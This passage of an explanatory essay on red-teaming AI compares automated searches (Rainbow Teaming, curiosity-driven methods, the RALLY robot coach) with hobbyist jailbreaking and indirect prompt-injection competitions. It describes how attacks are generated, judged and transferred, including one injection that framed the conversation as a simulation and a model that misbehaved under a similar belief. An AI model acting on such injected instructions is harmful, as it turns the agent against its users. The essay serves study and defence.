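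TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes shot into its own goal. In one position, an opponent walked slowly past three defenders with the ball and scored. TiZero's players always sprint, and they try to block opponents instead of tackling them.

A human opponent could probably exploit that last weakness by slowing down. The other mistakes may matter less in real matches, because MADRID can put players in places they would never reach in ordinary play.

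Most of the comparison teams are earlier versions of TiZero, and a mistake they all share with it produces no regret. Luck can also inflate the scores, because the game is partly random and MADRID averages only four repetitions of each test, then keeps the highest averages. Suppose a comparison team scores from some position 30% of the time, and TiZero playing against its copy never scores or concedes from there. The chance that the comparison team scores in all four tests is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, so about eight in 1,000 such positions would get a regret of 1 when the true value is 0.3. A tester should replay the archived positions before relying on their scores.

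### Rainbow Teaming

Rainbow Teaming, also from Samvelyan's thesis, searches for prompts that make a language model give harmful answers. In the main experiments, its archive is a 10-by-10 grid, with kinds of harm, such as fraud, on one side and styles of attack, such as role play or misspelling, on the other.

The method uses three language models. The program picks a stored prompt and a target cell, preferring cells whose current prompts are weak. A model called the mutator rewrites the prompt to fit that cell, first for the kind of harm and then for the style. If the result is too similar to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise, the model under test answers it. A judge model compares this answer with the tested model's answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer. The judge votes several times, with the answers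 presented in both orders, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first.

After 2,000 rounds against a small version of Meta's Llama 2, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive worked. The figure was similar for Llama 3 and 98% for two less guarded models, Mistral 7B and Vicuna. Success rates alone don't show how varied the prompts are. Without the similarity filter, the rate against Llama 2 rose to 99%, but the archive became less informative because the average similarity between prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 means identical wording.

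Meta has used Rainbow Teaming to test and improve its Llama 3 models since version 3.1. The published success rates are for models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. Rainbow Teaming also needs a lot of computation, and people have to choose the categories in advance. The search has no cell for a category that nobody thought of, although it may still find an attack of that kind by accident.

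### Successors, and curiosity

Later methods change different parts of this design. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), the mutator rewrites prompts from the point of view of expert red-teamers or ordinary users. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains the model that writes the attacks, whereas Rainbow Teaming improves only the stored prompts.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the grid with "species", groups of prompts whose texts are alike, so nobody has to choose categories beforehand. Samvelyan had proposed a similar idea, an archive that adds categories as it discovers new attacks. A weakness of grouping by text is that two prompts with different wording can exploit the same fault.

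Curiosity-driven red-teaming uses the same idea as the curious agents that test game maps. Researchers train a language model by reinforcement learning to write prompts, and reward it both for harmful answers from the target and for prompts unlike its earlier ones, so it gets less reward for a trick it has used many times. Unlike an archive with 100 cells, the trained model can keep writing new prompts indefinitely, but like the map-testing agents, it may forget what it has found.

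### A coach that reads the robot's program

The search methods above find failures but don't repair them. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (Yoo, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines finding and repairing failures in a method called RALLY. The robots' policies are ordinary programs. A language model writes the program, tests it in simulation and revises it, and the finished program then controls the robot without the model.

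Yoo and colleagues use the name Bob for the system that writes the program, and add a second language model called Alice. In each of eight cycles, Alice reads the program and the records of its runs and looks for a weakness. If the program locates an object only at the start, for example, Alice might move the object halfway through. Alice builds several altered scenes, checks which ones make the program fail and gives one to Bob. Bob has two attempts to revise the program. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better in the new scene and no worse in any earlier one.

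Alice could easily defeat any robot by making the task impossible, so her score depends on whether Bob can learn from the failure:

score = (1 − success rate before) × (improvement in success rate two cycles later)

If success rises from 20% to 80%, Alice scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Alice scores 0 for an impossible scene, because success doesn't improve, and only 0.01 for a scene in which success rises from 90% to 100%. Lauffer and colleagues address the same self-sabotage problem differently, using rational adversaries.

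Yoo and colleagues tested the finished programs on 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, and varied the objects, positions, cameras and backgrounds. Neither Alice nor Bob could access the test scenes. The table gives average success rates for three existing systems and for RALLY-Bob, which the team designed so that Alice could read its decisions easily.

| System in Bob's role | Alone | With Alice | Gain in percentage points |
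| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASPIRE | 60.7% | 80.6% | 19.9 |
| RHO | 47.6% | 62.6% | 15.0 |
| GaP | 47.0% | 60.7% | 13.7 |
| RALLY-Bob | 65.5% | 83.2% | 17.7 |

The extra practice doesn't explain these gains. On 12 of the tasks, ASPIRE gained 14.8 points with Alice, but practising on random scenes left it 0.3 points worse. When Alice could see the records of the runs but not the program, the gain was only 2.5 points.

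That last result also limits how far the findings apply to other AI systems, because most of the benefit came from reading the policy, and nobody can yet read a neural network's policy in the same way. Alice also needed guidelines on what kinds of change to propose, so the tests are better evidence of robustness to familiar kinds of change than to unexpected ones.

The team then ran the programs on a real robot arm without further revision. The arm had to put a can in a box, with 20 trials for each condition. Under ordinary conditions, Bob's unrefined program succeeded 8 times and the one refined with Alice succeeded all 20 times. The unrefined program failed every trial in which something hid the can from the main camera or the box moved during the attempt. The refined program succeeded 14 times when the can was hidden and all 20 times when the box moved.

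Choosing good practice scenes also helped more than using a stronger model. On 30 of the simulated tasks, ASPIRE reached 82.6% at $7.62 a task with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Alice, compared with 71.1% at $22.82 a task with the more capable Claude Fable 5.2 and no Alice.

### For fun, for prizes and for records

People were breaking chatbots by hand before most of these programs existed. *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025) draws on interviews with 28 of these people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The interviewees included security professionals, professors, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

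Most of the people attacking chatbots did it out of curiosity or for fun, in sessions that lasted between 15 minutes and an afternoon. Some also worried about what would happen if nobody looked for flaws in public, and one hoped to be hired to do it. Speedrunners have similar motives, and both groups get recognition from other enthusiasts. But speedrunners have an agreed measure of success, completion time, whereas people attacking a chatbot often stopped when the output seemed good enough.

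Attack competitions add prize money and a common task. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran one on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or web page. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. An attack normally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal this in its final answer to the user.

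Participants' attacks succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. As in OpenAI's Arena, the average leaves out much of the risk. Participants found at least one attack that worked against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted.

One participant wrote all 63 versions of an attack that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. It presented the conversation to the agent as a simulation, and a similar belief caused Claude Mythos 5 to misbehave without any attacker. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. Similarly, 64% of the prompts that Rainbow Teaming found against Llama 2 worked on Mistral, but only 1% of those found against Mistral worked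 on Llama 2. A tester with limited time may therefore learn more by attacking the most robust model available.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a competition that paid $200 for the shortest working prompt in each challenge. A rival could take the prize with a shorter prompt, much as a speedrunner takes a record with a faster run. This kind of prize probably encourages people to refine a known attack, whereas a prize for the first attack of a new kind would encourage exploration.

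The groups also treat their discoveries differently. Inie and colleagues found that hobbyists shared prompts freely and were careful about credit. One interviewee insisted that most of the examples in a popular blog post were other people's. But the hobbyists had no shared standards for keeping records, and much of their knowledge was in screenshots scattered across Twitter, Reddit and Discord. Most kept no organised record of their own prompts, though many thought they should.

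A screenshot shows only that a failure happened once, and is much less useful than the recorded inputs behind Wind Waker's Barrier Skip. Competition organisers keep better records because they store every attempt and can rerun it.

### What counts as red-teaming

Researchers and hackers don't agree on what red-teaming is. When Inie and colleagues asked their interviewees what they called the activity, only four said "red teaming", and the other answers ranged from "prompt engineering" to "alchemy". Inie and colleagues settled on a definition that requires working by hand, which excludes Rainbow Teaming.

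*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* describes military red teaming as a structured way to challenge accepted ideas, which the US Army developed after intelligence failures in Iraq. A military red team might question whether a plan makes sense. Most of the AI trials above only count a system's bad outputs, so they wouldn't reveal that a chatbot was unsuitable for the job in the first place.

Sven Cattell, who founded the AI Village at the hacker conference DEF CON, has criticised public red-teaming, arguing that developers' documentation of what a model is supposed to do is too fragmented for outsiders to test the model against it. Skyrim players couldn't tell whether Bethesda had intended the bucket trick either, but that hardly mattered to them, whereas a red-teamer who wants a developer to fix something has to show that it is a flaw.

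Microsoft's red team takes a broader approach, starting with the harm a product could do in actual use and working backwards to possible attacks. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 of the team's operations between 2021 and 2024. It distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, which compares models on a fixed set of questions and can measure only the kinds of harm somebody has already defined.

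The team found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimised ones. One model usually refused illegal requests in typed text but often complied when the instructions were in a picture. In another product, an outdated video component let an attacker reach the company's internal systems. That weakness had nothing to do with the AI model, so testing the model alone would have missed it. Many of the best speedrunning tricks likewise don't involve a game's characters.

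Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that users can cause failures without meaning to. They tested how chatbots respond to users in distress, for example, and think a harmful answer is probably worse when the user wasn't trying to get one. A search that only imitates attackers could easily miss such failures.

### When the same attack fails the next time

Speedrunners can replay a recorded run exactly, but a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half worked again on Claude and GPT models.

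Because a failure may occur only some of the time, testers can repeat each test and report how often it fails. Bullwinkel and colleagues did this when they tested an image generator for gender bias, producing 50 images from each prompt. The number of repetitions needed depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. If an attack works 5% of the time, a tester who tries it once will miss it 95% of the time, but an attacker with 50 attempts has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of at least one success.

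The competition judged each attempt only once because there were so many. Its success rates are still useful for comparing models, but they don't show how reliable any particular attack is.

### Resets outside a game

A tester can restore a conversation as easily as a speedrunner loads a savestate. In Gray Swan's competition, each attempt began from the same stored conversation. Robots and cars are much harder to reset, and a failed test may damage something or hurt someone.

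RALLY gets around this by searching in simulation and using the real machine only to confirm the result. This worked well for a robot arm moving small objects on a table. A robotaxi is a much harder case, because the search can only find situations the simulator can represent. If the simulated city has no loose traffic cones, for example, the search cannot test what happens when one is placed on the car's bonnet.

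### Deciding what is harmful

A football simulator can detect whether the ball went in, but programs that judge language can disagree badly about whether a prompt succeeded. When Samvelyan used Rainbow Teaming to look for 100 specific harmful behaviours, one automatic classifier counted 66 successful prompts and another counted 8. In a separate test on computer security, an automatic check found that every prompt had worked on all four models, while human experts judged that 80% to 94% had worked.

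Red-teamers have several partial solutions. They can check what an agent did instead of what it wrote, as Gray Swan's software did by looking for the exact harmful action. They can also have a language model pick the worse of two answers, because models match people's judgments more closely when comparing answers than when scoring them one at a time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automatic judges good enough for simple cases such as hate speech, but relied on specialists in fields like medicine. These methods don't settle what should count as harm when people disagree about it.

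### Models that change and attacks that leak

Players can study a Super Mario 64 cartridge for decades because the game on it doesn't change, but companies keep changing their AI models. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed described prompts that soon stopped working. When an old attack fails, the developer may have fixed the weakness, or that wording may just no longer trigger it.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The success rate fell from 45% on the older model to 16% on the newer one. Some of that drop is probably real improvement, but the comparison favours the newer model because participants had adapted some attacks to the older model and none to the newer one. A fair test needs new attacks on each new model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and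 a three-week contest on agents in the software that customers use.

Publishing attacks lets other researchers check them, but it also helps anyone who wants to misuse them. Gray Swan therefore gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the full collection to government institutes in Britain and the United States. It publicly released the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen that hadn't worked on any closed model. This is a reasonable compromise, but it prevents outside researchers from studying the most important attacks. The KataGo researchers could be much more open because their attacks only make a program lose at Go, which harms nobody.

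Samvelyan argues that Rainbow Teaming is less suitable for criminals because it needs a lot of computation and isn't good at producing one particular harmful text. The first reason gets weaker as computation gets cheaper.

### Fixing one attack or the whole class

Samvelyan also used Rainbow Teaming's prompts to make a model more resistant to attack. He ran the search 15 times against the small Llama 2 model to produce 1,500 prompts, then trained the model to refuse 1,200 of them. The attack success rate on the other 300 fell from 92% to 0.3%, and the model scored almost as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

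He then ran the search again on the repaired model, and 39% of the prompts it found worked. The 300 test prompts had come from the same kind of search against the same unrepaired model, so they were probably similar to the training prompts. The new search could adapt to the repair, much as new adversaries adapted to each defended version of KataGo. The fall from 92% to 39% is still a large improvement, but anyone who saw only the 0.3% result would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

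Samvelyan expects alternating between search and training to make the model more robust, but he didn't test further rounds. Microsoft has used repeated cycles of this kind on its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't expect such cycles to remove every weakness, and warn that a fix can introduce new risks. They aim to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain from it. RALLY guards against one common side effect, the loss of an old skill while learning a new one, by requiring that a new program do no worse in earlier scenes.

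Dziemian and colleagues propose limiting the damage in another way, by restricting what an agent can do after it reads text from an untrusted source. Such a limit could work even against attacks nobody has found yet. Their competition can't show how much it would help, because they tested the models with additional filters and safeguards switched off.
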